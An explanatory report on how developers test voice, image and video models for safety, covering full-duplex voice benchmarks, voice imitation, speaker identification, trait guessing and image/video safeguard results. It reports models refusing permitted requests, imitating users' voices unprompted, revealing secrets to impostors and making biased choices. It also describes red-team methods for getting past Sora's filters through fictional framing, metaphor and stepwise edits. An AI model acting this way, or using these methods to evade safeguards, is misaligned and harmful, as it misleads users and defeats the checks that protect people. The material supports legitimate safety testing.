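AVM waited for silence before it answered, so a short pause or a noise could make it start too early. GPT-Live is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time, and it decides many times a second whether to talk, wait, interrupt or use a tool. In a test of AVM, one recording led to one answer, but with GPT-Live the timing of each sound is part of the prompt, so moving a pause by a second could change the result.

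A user might ask how to get into a locked phone, hesitate, and then explain that it belonged to their late father. A model that answers during the hesitation may refuse a reasonable request. If the user instead says the phone is their ex-partner's, a model that answers during the hesitation could give the first steps of a harmful answer. Testers can play the model both versions of the request, varying the length of the pause.

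#### Interruptions and listening noises

Most existing full-duplex tests measure conversation quality. The first version of Full-Duplex-Bench covers four skills: staying silent when the user pauses, taking turns smoothly, handling interruptions, and producing backchannels, the short sounds such as "mhmm" that let a speaker know someone is listening. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher on this benchmark than GPT-Realtime-2.1, but the benchmark doesn't directly measure violations.

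The measurements are still useful for safety testing. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) explains that version 1.5 of the benchmark sorts what a model does after an interruption into four groups. The model may respond to the interruption, resume what it was saying, signal that it didn't hear properly, or produce something irrelevant or nothing. The benchmark also measures how long the model takes to stop talking and to begin its next response.

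Suppose a user asks about the normal dose of a painkiller and interrupts the answer to say that they want to die. Resuming the explanation of doses would be a serious failure, even though the explanation was acceptable a moment earlier. How quickly the model stops also matters, because at 150 words a minute, a model that takes two seconds to stop will say another five words.

When a user murmurs "yeah" or makes another backchannel (a short sound that shows they are listening) during a warning, the model should finish the warning. A model that treats every sound as an interruption would cut its safety messages short, and a transcript that omits the murmur wouldn't show why.

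#### Scripted and adaptive callers

*EchoChain* (2026) describes a trade-off between realism and comparable scores when these tests are automated. In FD-Bench, the simulated user follows a fixed script, so every model gets the same words. But the user can't react to what the model says, and an interruption may arrive after the model has finished or make no sense as a reply. Version 2 of Full-Duplex-Bench uses an automated examiner that adapts to the model. Its conversations are more realistic, but scores are hard to compare because each model gets different interruptions at different moments.

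The adaptive caller is better at finding failures, and the scripted one is better at checking whether a new version has fixed them. A compromise is to script the words of the interruption and trigger it at a set point in the model's answer, such as the tenth word. Testers can then compare the violation rate with and without the interruption to measure an effect that OpenAI noticed only anecdotally in GPT-4o.

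*EchoChain* also points out that the first two versions of Full-Duplex-Bench check when a model yields and resumes, but not how well it reasons afterwards. For safety, the reasoning is often the harder part. A model may stop when the user interrupts to say the person taking the medicine is a child, then continue to give the adult dose.

*From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026), which adapts Full-Duplex-Bench to French, predicts that pause handling will depend little on language, because the model mainly has to detect silence. It predicts that interruption handling will depend on language most, because the model has to understand the new request. A developer with a limited budget could therefore test pauses in a few languages and spend more on testing interruptions in each language it supports.

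#### When the model should interrupt

A full-duplex model can also fail by staying quiet. *DuplexAct* (2026) includes cases where the user describes doing something dangerous and the model should interrupt. To pass, the model must identify the specific danger and explain why it is dangerous or what to do instead. Announcing an interruption isn't enough, and the grader must fail the response if the evidence is ambiguous.

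The grader judges only what the model says, so testers also need to record when the model says it. A correct warning about a ladder is useless if it comes after the user has climbed it. Testers should include similar but safe conversations too, because a model that interrupts everyone could pass every dangerous case.

#### Changes behind the voice

At launch, GPT-Live passed harder questions to GPT-5.5. OpenAI ran its July evaluations with this delegation switched on, to match the product. But it planned to keep replacing the background model, so the answers can change even if the voice model doesn't. Through the API, outside developers can also pair GPT-Live-1 with a third-party model and set its tone and pace in their own instructions. OpenAI's results for ChatGPT don't cover those combinations, so each app's developer has to run its own tests.

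ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers have had a newer voice model, GPT-Live-1.1, since 15 October, and OpenAI opened it to developers on 20 November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) in *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026). OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for the new version, and the July scores are for GPT-Live-1. Among other improvements, GPT-Live-1.1 recognizes letters and numbers more reliably. This helps with booking references, but the model may now also understand spelled-out requests that GPT-Live-1 misheard, so testers should repeat any that seemed safe before.

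## Testing for violations in the sound of a voice

Tests that grade only a transcript miss violations in the sound of the model's voice, such as a threatening tone or an imitation of the user's voice. Other violations appear in the transcript but may do more harm when people hear them. The table pairs the main violations with similar outputs that a policy may permit.

| Possible violation | What a transcript leaves out | Permitted counterpart |
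|---|---|---|
| Speaking in the voice of the user or another real person | Whose voice it is | The same words in a preset voice |
| A childlike voice in sexual content | The speaker's apparent age | A child character in a bedtime story |
| A threatening delivery | The tone | A villain in an audio drama |
| Performing a copyrighted song | The tune | A song whose copyright has expired |
| A false claim presented as news | How convincing it sounds | The same claim, followed by a correction |
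| Naming a stranger from their voice | The voice that the model heard | Naming a speaker who has introduced themselves |

OpenAI's red teamers tested GPT-Live on child-coded voices, impersonation, speaker identification, guesses about sensitive traits, self-harm, emotional reliance, scams and manipulation, and distorted audio. OpenAI said the model already complied with policy in some areas and gave voice cloning and impersonation as examples. It didn't give a full list or publish scores for the voice-specific categories, so outsiders can't tell how the model first did on child-coded voices or speaker identification.

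### Imitating the user or another person

In 2024, OpenAI described GPT-4o's unprompted imitations of users' voices as rare but gave no rate. Rare failures are hard to find by hand. If one conversation in 1,000 contains an imitation, a team that holds 500 conversations has a 61 percent chance of hearing none. It would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of hearing at least one.

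Software can search that many. *Moshi* (2024), the technical report on an early full-duplex model, describes a test that other developers could copy:

1. Generate 100 hours of conversation between the model and a second synthetic speaker.
2. Convert each segment of the model's speech into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice.
3. Compare that embedding with the first segment from the model and the first segment from the other speaker.
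4. Count the segments that are closer to the other speaker.

The test flagged 133 of 10,382 segments, or 1.3 percent. The share didn't rise between 20 and 45 seconds into the conversation, so the voice wasn't gradually drifting. The true rate of imitation may differ from 1.3 percent, because voice comparison is sometimes wrong, and someone would have to listen to the 133 segments to find out how many were real imitations. The test would also miss a change to a third voice that was still closer to Moshi's than to the other speaker's.

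*Moshi* attributes the result to training the model with one consistent voice. OpenAI trained GPT-4o in a similar way. If it did the same with GPT-Live, that would help explain why the newer model complied from the start.

Testers also need to try to make the model imitate a real person's voice, for example by playing it a recording of a colleague who has agreed to this and asking it to continue in that voice. ChatGPT limits GPT-Live to preset voices, but OpenAI lets eligible developers request custom voices through the API. A developer with a custom voice needs to repeat the imitation tests, since results for the preset voices may not apply to it.

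### Precision, recall and false alarms

GPT-4o's voice check is a classifier that cuts off any voice other than the chosen preset. OpenAI reported its precision, the share of flagged deviations that were real, and its recall, the share of real deviations that were flagged. Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, and recall was 1.0 in both cases.

A recall of 1.0 means that the classifier caught every deviation in the test that OpenAI counted as "meaningful". These included other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, and recordings of people. OpenAI didn't give the number of clips. If there were 100 deviations, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3 percent.

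Precision is harder to interpret because it depends on how common deviations were in the test, which OpenAI didn't report either. Suppose the test had 1,000 clips and half were deviations. The classifier caught all 500. For 96 percent of its alarms to be correct, it must have raised about 521, including 21 on the 500 normal clips, a false-alarm rate of about 4.2 percent.

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 deviates in real use, that the classifier gives one verdict per conversation, and that its false-alarm rate stays the same. Out of 100,000 conversations, the classifier catches all 100 that deviate, but it also raises about 4,160 false alarms among the other 99,900. Only about 2.3 percent of its alarms are correct, even though the same classifier scored 0.96 in the test.

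The answer depends heavily on what share of the test clips were deviations. If only a tenth were, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.46 percent, and about 18 percent of the alarms in use would be correct. The true false-alarm rate was probably below 4 percent, because a product that cut off that many normal conversations would annoy a lot of people, but the published figures are not enough to determine it.

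OpenAI acknowledged that the classifier disconnected more conversations than necessary in languages other than English. The difference between 0.95 and 0.96 looks too small to explain much of that, unless the two test sets contained different shares of deviations. Developers could measure the false-alarm rate directly by running the classifier on a large set of normal conversations in each language, then publish the results.

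### Childlike voices and erotic or threatening delivery

A classifier that checks whose voice the model is using may accept a preset voice that has become menacing or childlike. Testers therefore need to judge apparent age and delivery separately from the speaker's identity.

Because sexual audio that appears to feature a child may be illegal to create, testers should test the childlike voice and the sexual content separately. They can check whether the model can adopt a childlike voice in an innocent story, and whether it refuses sexual requests in its ordinary adult voice. If it can do the voice and sometimes fails to refuse, the developer should assume the model could combine the two and fix the problem without waiting for a recording as proof.

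People are good at recognising a child's voice when the recording is clear. The annotators for *VoxSafeBench* correctly identified 98.5 percent of the clips with a child's voice, compared with 91.2 percent of the clips with an emotional voice. But those clips imitated users, and the benchmark deliberately made the cues prominent. A model's voice could fall between adult and child. The test plan needs a rule for such cases, for example that a voice counts as childlike if most listeners think the speaker is under 18. Testers should try the rule on recordings of adults with naturally high voices, to check that it doesn't count them as childlike.

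OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech in GPT-4o because such speech could be more evocative or harmful than the same content in text. The safeguard was a text classifier run on a transcript of the user's request. It could detect an explicit request, but not an answer that became erotic without one.

On synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for both sexual content and gore, up from 0.76 and 0.61 for Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI doesn't say whether the graders heard the answers, so the scores may reflect only the words.

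Testers can isolate the effect of delivery by keeping the words the same. They record the model saying an ordinary sentence neutrally, then try role-play or style instructions that might make the same sentence sound erotic or threatening. Listeners rate all the recordings without knowing which instructions produced them. Whether a threatening delivery is a violation also depends on context, because it may be acceptable between characters in a drama but could be intimidation in a voicemail for a named person. Listeners should also note sounds other than speech, since OpenAI warns that a transcript can omit background noises and sound effects in a model's output.

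### Singing and copied recordings

A model can infringe copyright by reproducing a song's words, its tune or a particular recording. A text filter might recognise the words, but it can't detect a hummed tune. For GPT-4o, OpenAI adapted some text filters to audio and built other filters to detect music.

Testers should ask the model to sing both copyrighted songs and permitted ones, such as an original tune or a song old enough to be out of copyright. A model that refuses all singing avoids copyright violations, but it also refuses acceptable requests, such as a parent asking for a lullaby.

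Models can also copy material from their training data when no one asks them to sing. *Moshi* notes that a speech model may reproduce not only words but also the speaker's pitch and tone, and even background music. To measure this, the developers found a 16-second segment that occurred especially often in the training data, generated up to 100,000 samples from each version of the model, and counted how many copied the segment exactly.

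An early version reproduced the segment in up to 0.19 percent of samples when given no opening audio. When the developers supplied the first three seconds, it continued with an exact copy at least 98 percent of the time. Removing frequently repeated segments from the training data brought both figures to zero. A developer that tests only requests for songs could miss this copying, so it should also play the model openings from recordings in its training data. The drop to zero was measured for only one segment and only for exact copies. The developers found candidates mainly by matching text, which wouldn't work for a hummed tune.

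### False claims in a convincing voice

Red teamers got GPT-4o to repeat false information and make up conspiracy theories. A transcript would reveal these failures, but the testers worried that an emotional or emphatic voice would make the claims more persuasive.

OpenAI tested persuasion on more than 3,800 people in US states with uncompetitive Senate races. Audio clips from GPT-4o shifted opinions about 78 percent as much as clips made by people, and conversations with it shifted them about 65 percent as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effects were close to zero. The study compared an AI voice with a human one, so it doesn't show whether speech is more persuasive than the same words in text. OpenAI rated voice as a lower persuasion risk than text, but it measured the two in different ways.

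*Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), a later audit for the news-rating company NewsGuard, tested how readily three voice products would repeat false claims. The auditors tested each product on 20 claims. For each claim, they asked a neutral question, asked a leading question and requested a script that presented the claim as true. ChatGPT Voice repeated the falsehood in 13 of 60 answers, Gemini Live in 14 and Amazon's Alexa+ in none. When the auditors asked for a script, ChatGPT and Gemini complied about half the time.

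Results varied by topic. ChatGPT Voice repeated none of the false health claims but a third of the foreign disinformation. Amazon credited Alexa+'s score of zero partly to its agreements with news organisations. An assistant could also score zero by refusing to discuss the news, but Blachez and colleagues report that Alexa+ often explained why a claim was false.

The auditors published no text comparison, so the audit doesn't show that the voice versions were easier to mislead. A developer could test this by giving the same claims to its text and voice products. To measure the effect of delivery, it could present one false script to separate groups as text, as flat speech and in the style of a news bulletin, then compare how many people believe it. The developer would have to correct the claim afterwards. In its own study, OpenAI played participants clips supporting the opposite view.

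### Identifying a speaker

GPT-4o's rule on naming speakers lets it identify someone from their words, such as when they introduce themselves, but not from the sound of their voice. The model may also attribute a famous quotation, so if an unknown person recites the opening of the Gettysburg Address, it should name Abraham Lincoln as the source. It should refuse to name a celebrity who says an ordinary sentence.

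OpenAI tested both sides of the rule on an early version and on the version it released in 2024:

| Correct response | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to identify the speaker | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Answer a permitted question | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Forbidden identifications fell from 17 to 2 percent. Refusals of permitted questions also fell, from 30 to 17 percent, so the model hadn't simply become more reluctant to answer.

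Testers should include voices that the model is likely to recognise, because a model that declines to name an obscure person may simply not know who it is. They can also play the same voice with and without a spoken introduction. The model should name the speaker when the introduction is included and refuse when it isn't.

A model should sometimes notice whose voice it is hearing. *VoxSafeBench* tests whether a model that has heard one person's secret will reveal it to an impostor. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in that test, still revealed it about 36 percent of the time. A ban on naming strangers shouldn't stop a model from recognising that a different person has started talking.

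### Guessing a speaker's traits

OpenAI divided questions about a speaker's traits into two groups. GPT-4o had to refuse to infer traits that sound can't establish, including race, religion, politics, intelligence, occupation and criminal history. It could answer questions about traits that a voice might reveal, such as accent or nationality, if it hedged. For example, "They sound like they have a British accent" is acceptable because it describes the sound, but "They are British" goes beyond that, since people can acquire an accent by living abroad.

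The early version behaved correctly 60 percent of the time, and the released version 84 percent. These scores combine questions the model should answer with questions it should refuse, so they don't show whether the remaining 16 percent were forbidden guesses or unnecessary refusals. If the test had equal numbers of each kind of question and every failure was a forbidden guess, the released model would have answered 32 percent of the questions it should have refused.

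Results for separate traits are more useful. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, asked 13 models about eight traits, using more than 22,000 clips of real speech. These are the refusal rates for three of the models:

| Trait | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Omni-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| Income | 94% | 46% | 0% |
| Education | 65% | 29% | 0% |
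| Accent | 54% | 1% | 0% |
| Age | 26% | 0% | 1% |
| Health | 20% | 1% | 2% |

GPT-4o-Audio refused far more often than the other models, but it answered most questions about health, arguably the most private trait on the list. Wang, Lin and colleagues treat every refusal as good for privacy. Under OpenAI's rule, however, the model should have given a hedged answer about accent, so its 54 percent refusal rate on that trait is a fault. Testers therefore have to write down the right response for each trait before they count refusals.

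Some models guess traits more accurately than chance. In *VoxSafeBench*, which reuses some of the HearSay recordings, Gemini 3 Flash was right about a speaker's income bracket 51.7 percent of the time, versus 33.3 percent for random guessing. Its answers are still unacceptable because it was wrong about nearly half the speakers. Many of the HearSay clips came from public lectures, so the models may have picked up clues from the recording as well as the voice.

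A model can act on a guess without stating it. *VoxSafeBench* plays a model the same description of a job candidate in a man's voice and a woman's, then asks which candidate is more suitable. In one example, Qwen3-Omni chose the man for a senior technical job, whichever voice came first. Results like this were partly due to the wording of the question. Across the models, offering a neutral option raised the share of fair answers from 2.8 to 14.3 percent, but most answers were still unfair.

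### Listening, labelling and timing

Testers can't yet rely on another model to do the listening. In *SpeakerSleuth*, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) took dialogues with five turns by the same speaker, altered the voice in one of those turns, and asked twelve audio models whether the voice stayed the same. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 64.7 percent, where guessing would score about 50. It detected 72 percent of switches between a man's and a woman's voice, but only 39 percent of switches to a similar voice. Newer models may do better.

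When the researchers added the other speakers' lines as text, Gemini detected only 47 percent of the switches between a man's and a woman's voice. Without a reference recording of the right voice, it detected 38 percent. Human listeners may not make the same mistakes, but as a precaution, testers can easily play them the preset voice first and have them judge the sound before they read the transcript.

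Software is better at ranking voices than at deciding whether a voice has changed. The best embedding method picked the closest of three voices 99 percent of the time, but no embedding method scored above 65 percent at detecting a change. A team with thousands of recordings could have software rank them by similarity to the preset voice, then listen to the least similar first. The team should also listen to a random sample of the rest to find out what the ranking misses.

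A labelling procedure could work like this:

1. Record the user and the model on separate tracks with a shared clock, and keep the original audio.
2. Have two people listen independently, without seeing each other's labels.
3. Label the voice, its apparent age, the delivery, any other sounds and the words separately.
4. Mark when the problem starts and ends, and when any safeguard reacts.
5. Play the clip to a third person if the first two disagree.

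Separate labels keep one problem from hiding another and keep lesser faults out of the violation rate. For example, GPT-4o sometimes spoke other languages with a non-native accent, which may be unfair to speakers of those languages but isn't impersonation.

The times when an imitation starts and stops show how much of it the user heard. If it starts 42 seconds into a call and the safeguard stops it at 43.5 seconds, the user has heard about four words at a normal speaking rate. Four words may be harmless in the middle of a recipe, but they could be enough for a threat.

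Software can narrow down when a voice starts to change gradually. *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (2026) divided long recordings into two-second pieces and compared each piece with a reference voice. Similarity fell over time for every synthetic voice, but it also fell for recordings of real people, so part of the decline came from the measurement. Testers should run the same comparison on a human speaker and investigate only when the model's voice drifts further than the human's. Someone still has to listen to find the exact moment the change begins, because a two-second piece can contain five words.

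## Testing image and video generators

A fake nude of a classmate does harm as soon as other people see it, whereas a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon hurt no one until somebody follows them. The image can do this harm without being accurate or useful, so testers can't dismiss it the way an expert might dismiss weapon instructions that wouldn't work.

Pictures can also contain instructions. OpenAI's *System Card* (April 2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a test in which the company asked the model for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert found a few accurate enough that they might help. A team testing a generator therefore needs subject specialists as well as people who can judge nudity, violence and likeness.

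The developer can hold back a picture or video until checks on it are complete. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), on the company's first video generator, notes that a video already takes a few seconds to make, which leaves time for extra checks without slowing the product down.

### Harmful pictures from harmless words

Testers usually begin with plain requests for prohibited pictures and then try disguising the requests. The outside testers of Sora found that medical, science-fiction and fantasy settings weakened its safeguards against sexual content until OpenAI added further safeguards. They also used suggestive wording and metaphors, and relied on the model to infer what they meant. A filter that looks for forbidden words would find few in such requests.

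Image and video generators can produce content that violates policy even when the user didn't want it. Someone might ask for a battlefield on the morning after a famous defeat without mentioning corpses, but a realistic generator may well include them. Natural examples of such prompts are scarce, so OpenAI had GPT-4 write extra test prompts for areas such as unintentionally sexual content.

In April, OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 with prompts designed to cause violations, and 685 of the resulting pictures broke the rules. A check of the prompt text would have missed 156 of them, or 23 percent.

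Testers should also run each prompt several times. Sora starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a video, so the same words can produce different results. If a harmless prompt leads to a violation one time in 50, a single attempt has a 2 percent chance of revealing the problem, and 50 attempts have a 64 percent chance.

### Editing photographs of real people

In March 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) introduced an image generator in ChatGPT that can produce photorealistic pictures and transform uploaded ones. A request to add handcuffs to an uploaded picture is harmless if the picture shows a cartoon burglar, but it could produce a damaging fake if the picture is a photograph of a local councillor. Sora's testers found that people could turn harmless uploads into prohibited sexual, violent or deepfake content, and OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger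 filters.

The red teamers also worked in steps, choosing the most worrying result from many attempts and starting the next round from it. This let them reach content that no single prompt could produce. Each edit may look minor on its own, so testers should compare the last picture with the original photograph. They should also record the step at which a safeguard intervened.

Better editing makes these tests more important. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), the model follows instructions more reliably over several rounds of editing and better preserves the subjects of reference photos. These improvements help people retouch family portraits, but they would also help someone make a recognisable fake.

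A user can ask for a real person by name, by description or by uploading a photograph, and each method may trigger a different safeguard. Sora rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures. This doesn't stop a user from uploading a photograph, and it may do little to stop a description that fits only one person. Testers should try the same scene with all three methods. They can also request it with an invented person for comparison.

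Filters for deceptive pictures can also block acceptable ones. In a test on about 500 synthetic prompts, Sora's filter for deceptive election content caught 98 percent of the violations, but about one in nine of the prompts it flagged was acceptable.

### Three checks and three outcomes in ChatGPT Images 2.5

The safeguards in ChatGPT Images 2.5 work in this order:

1. Before the request reaches the image generator, a language model checks whether it violates policy and refuses it if so.
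2. A safety reasoning model, trained to consider the user's intent as well as the policy, examines all the text and pictures supplied to the generator. It can stop the generation.
3. The same reasoning model examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported how the whole system handled prompts designed to cause violations. The test covered two versions of the new model, Sunburst and Flare, and the older Images 2.0. OpenAI classed each result as "safe" if the prompt led to a harmless picture, "blocked" if a safeguard stopped the attempt and the user saw no picture, or "shown" if an unsafe picture would have passed every check.

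| Model | Safe | Blocked | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

Both new models turned more of the prompts into safe pictures, which is the clearest change. Neither model's "shown" rate differs significantly from that of Images 2.0.

Flare produced safe pictures more often than Sunburst, but among the attempts that didn't end in a safe picture, the safeguards missed a larger share with Flare (6.8 percent) than with Sunburst (4.7 percent). That gap may be due to chance, but it illustrates why a developer needs to know both how often the model produces something unsafe and how often the safeguards catch it.

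The balance between the two varies much more by subject. These are Sunburst's results in seven of the nine categories:

| Category | Safe | Blocked | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
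| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |

Sunburst produced harmless pictures for most political prompts. This is often possible because a generator can draw a politician giving a speech instead of an invented scandal. Requests for sexual pictures have fewer harmless versions, which may be why nearly nine in ten were blocked.

The "shown" rates for political and sexual content are low, but the sexual rate depends far more on the checks. If the checks missed 5 percent of the unsafe attempts in each category, unsafe pictures would get through on about 4.5 percent of the sexual prompts and 0.5 percent of the political ones. A developer that changes its filters should therefore retest sexual content first.

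The safeguards are the weaker part of the system for prompts about wrongdoing. Only 13 percent of these prompts produced an unsafe picture, but the safeguards missed more than a fifth of those pictures, compared with about 0.6 percent of the unsafe pictures for sexual content. Nudity is probably easier to recognise in a picture than something that would help a criminal.

These results don't measure over-refusal, because every prompt was meant to cause a violation. A refusal before generation also counts as a blocked unsafe image, even though no image exists and the model might have produced a harmless one. Testers can see what the model would have produced by sending it the same prompts with the pre-generation check switched off.

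### What each check caught in Images 2.0

OpenAI didn't break down the September results by safeguard, but it had done so in April for Images 2.0. It generated the pictures first, then tested whether each safeguard would have caught the bad ones. OpenAI had a model grade each picture ten times and used the consensus.

OpenAI tested the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before it draws.

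| Result | Standard | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that violated policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the check on the picture | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations caught by the check on the prompt | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations missed by both | 27 | 58 |

OpenAI trained the thinking mode to turn a disallowed request into a safe one. This mode produced so few violations that OpenAI had to rerun the prompts to collect enough of them. It produced violations less than a third as often as the standard mode, but the checks missed three times as large a share of its violations. So in both modes, a little under 1 percent of all pictures were violations that neither check caught.

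The likely explanation is that training removed the obvious violations and left the ones that are hardest to recognise. A developer that improves its model should expect its filters to catch a smaller share of violations, even if the filters are as good as before.

Checking both the prompt and the picture was worthwhile. In standard mode, the prompt check caught 60 violations that the picture check missed. A picture of a man at a desk with an envelope may look innocent even if the user asked for a real official taking a bribe. Another 27 violations got past both checks, fairly close to the about 20 expected if the two checks' mistakes had been unrelated.

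The April and September results for Images 2.0 differ, however. In April, undetected violations made up 0.9 percent of its pictures in standard mode, and in September the figure was 1.64 percent. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. It may have changed the prompts, the grader or the safeguards. The September test, which used the same prompts for both models, suggests that the newer model, Sunburst, is better, at 1.09 percent. Comparing Sunburst's figure with the April figure for Images 2.0 would suggest the opposite.

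### Realism

OpenAI named greater realism as a new safety challenge for ChatGPT Images 2.5, though it had already listed it for Images 2.0 in April. A violation rate can't fully capture this risk because it counts a crude fake from an old model and a convincing one from a new model equally.

Testers could measure how much more realistic a new model's pictures are than its predecessor's by mixing pictures from both with real photographs and asking people which are real. If they use the same prompts for both models, they can see which violations have become more convincing and rate those as more severe. They should also include permitted pictures, since a realistic but harmless scene may become deceptive when someone adds a false caption.

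Labels offer some protection after a picture leaves the product. ChatGPT Images 2.5 attaches C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from, and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. Testers can check whether each label survives cropping, compression and screenshots.

The September results describe a model that OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced the new version on 4 November, and the company's deployment safety page lists a separate system card for it. Images 2.6 can also animate pictures as GIFs, which prompts for still pictures don't test. People now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products. If one in a million contained an undetected violation, there would be 4,000 such images a week.

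### Checking frames and sound

A check that samples frames from a finished video can miss brief events, as can a model that samples frames from an uploaded video. In 2024, Sora's filter for deceptive election content checked one frame per second of the finished video, and its child-safety classifiers checked two per second.

Still frames also don't show movement, so a shove and a hug can look alike. Testers therefore need to watch the clip and compare their verdict with the filter's.

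Sora 2, released in September 2025, added synchronised sound. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes automated checks on frames, written descriptions of the scene and transcripts of the audio. These checks could catch a spoken threat, but not a violation in the sound itself. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) adds that the product blocked attempts to generate music that imitated living artists or existing works. OpenAI also set stricter policies for video than for still images because video is more realistic and adds motion and sound.

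A video can be a violation even if the picture and the sound are each acceptable. For example, footage of a real mayor at a desk and a recording of an actor reading a fictional confession are each harmless, but together they could make a convincing fake of the mayor confessing. Testers can separate the picture from the sound, as they do with uploaded videos.

### Testing Sora and Sora 2

External testers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 outputs from the first Sora between September and December 2024. OpenAI gave them successive versions of the product as it added safeguards. Earlier that year, red teamers had tested a version without the production safeguards.

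For Sora 2, OpenAI used internal red teamers and external testers from its Red Team Network. The external testers covered the main policy categories, youth safety, likeness and prohibited uploads, and tried to get around the safeguards. OpenAI didn't report how many people took part, where they were or how many videos they made, so readers can't tell whether this testing was as extensive as it was for the first Sora.

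The results for Sora 2 are more detailed. OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts from red teaming and ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which follows requests without the usual safety training. It then tested whether the product's checks would stop the unsafe videos and let the harmless ones through.

| Category | Unsafe content missed | Harmless content blocked |
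|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content with a likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |

The self-harm checks missed almost nothing, but they blocked more harmless videos than the checks in any other category. A film-maker working on a drama about depression would be more likely to have a harmless video blocked than someone making a war film. OpenAI may have considered this an acceptable tradeoff.

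Sora 2's percentages look worse than those for ChatGPT Images 2.5 partly because its miss rates are shares of unsafe content, while the "shown" rates for images are shares of all prompts, most of which led to safe pictures. The image checks missed 4.7 percent of the attempts with Sunburst that didn't end in a safe picture, which is close to the highest rate in the Sora 2 table. The prompts were also different, so neither product is clearly safer.

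For the first Sora, OpenAI tested input and output checks on about 200 prohibited samples of nudity and suggestive content. The input checks stopped 97.25 percent, and adding the output checks raised the total to 97.59 percent, a difference of about one sample. The output checks may still have been valuable against prompts outside the test.

Developers can also change features after testing. At launch, Sora 2 restricted uploads of photorealistic people. By March 2026, users could animate photographs of friends and family, under stricter rules than those for people who had registered their own likeness. The published results predate that feature, and a developer that loosens upload restrictions like this needs to test the newly allowed uploads separately. OpenAI closed the app the next month and scheduled the API to shut down on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora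 discontinuation*.

### Google, Microsoft and outside tests

Internal and external specialists red teamed Google's Veo 3 video generator, and a group outside the development team ran separate tests for governance and review, according to Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Model Card*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* model card, from May 2026, describes human red teaming by specialists outside the development team, supplemented by automated attacks.

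On 5 November, Nangia (2026) announced in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* that a newer version can generate and edit 15-second clips. Editing an existing video needs its own tests, because someone could alter only the moment that matters in a genuine clip.

Companies use different prompts and graders, so readers can't rank generators by comparing the companies' published results. Outside researchers can test several products with the same procedure. Ma and colleagues included two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, in their January 2026 evaluation. Such results are better for comparing products than for finding which safeguard to fix.

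Some developers publish little about their tests. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) reports tests on a range of adversarial scenarios, including severe ones, and describes the results as "broadly consistent with the prior model version". It doesn't give violation rates, categories or the number of prompts.

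## Testing for images that are illegal to create

A team can test an image generator for gore by making a gory picture, checking it and deleting it, but the same test for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may be a crime if it succeeds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, explains in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that British law bans creating or possessing CSAM in all contexts. Most companies have therefore relied on indirect methods to find out whether people could misuse their models to make it.

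Even with legal permission, a thorough test could produce a lot of illegal images. If a team made 3,000 attempts and the safeguard failed 1 percent of the time, the test would produce about 30 illegal images. The team could stop at the first one, which is enough to show that the safeguard needs work.

### The UK's scheme for authorised testers

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. The Home Office proposed this power in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) because companies were "legally blocked" from testing for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or faced significant legal risk if they did.

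AISI expects the government to authorise a small number of organisations, such as AI developers and charities. According to the memorandum, the minister could also authorise officials in government departments. Parliament has to approve the regulations, but the minister can then authorise individual testers without a vote.

The defence can cover testing whether someone made or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, and testing whether a tool can create it, whatever its maker intended. The Act also includes activities "in connection with" a test, which would presumably cover storing the results long enough to grade them.

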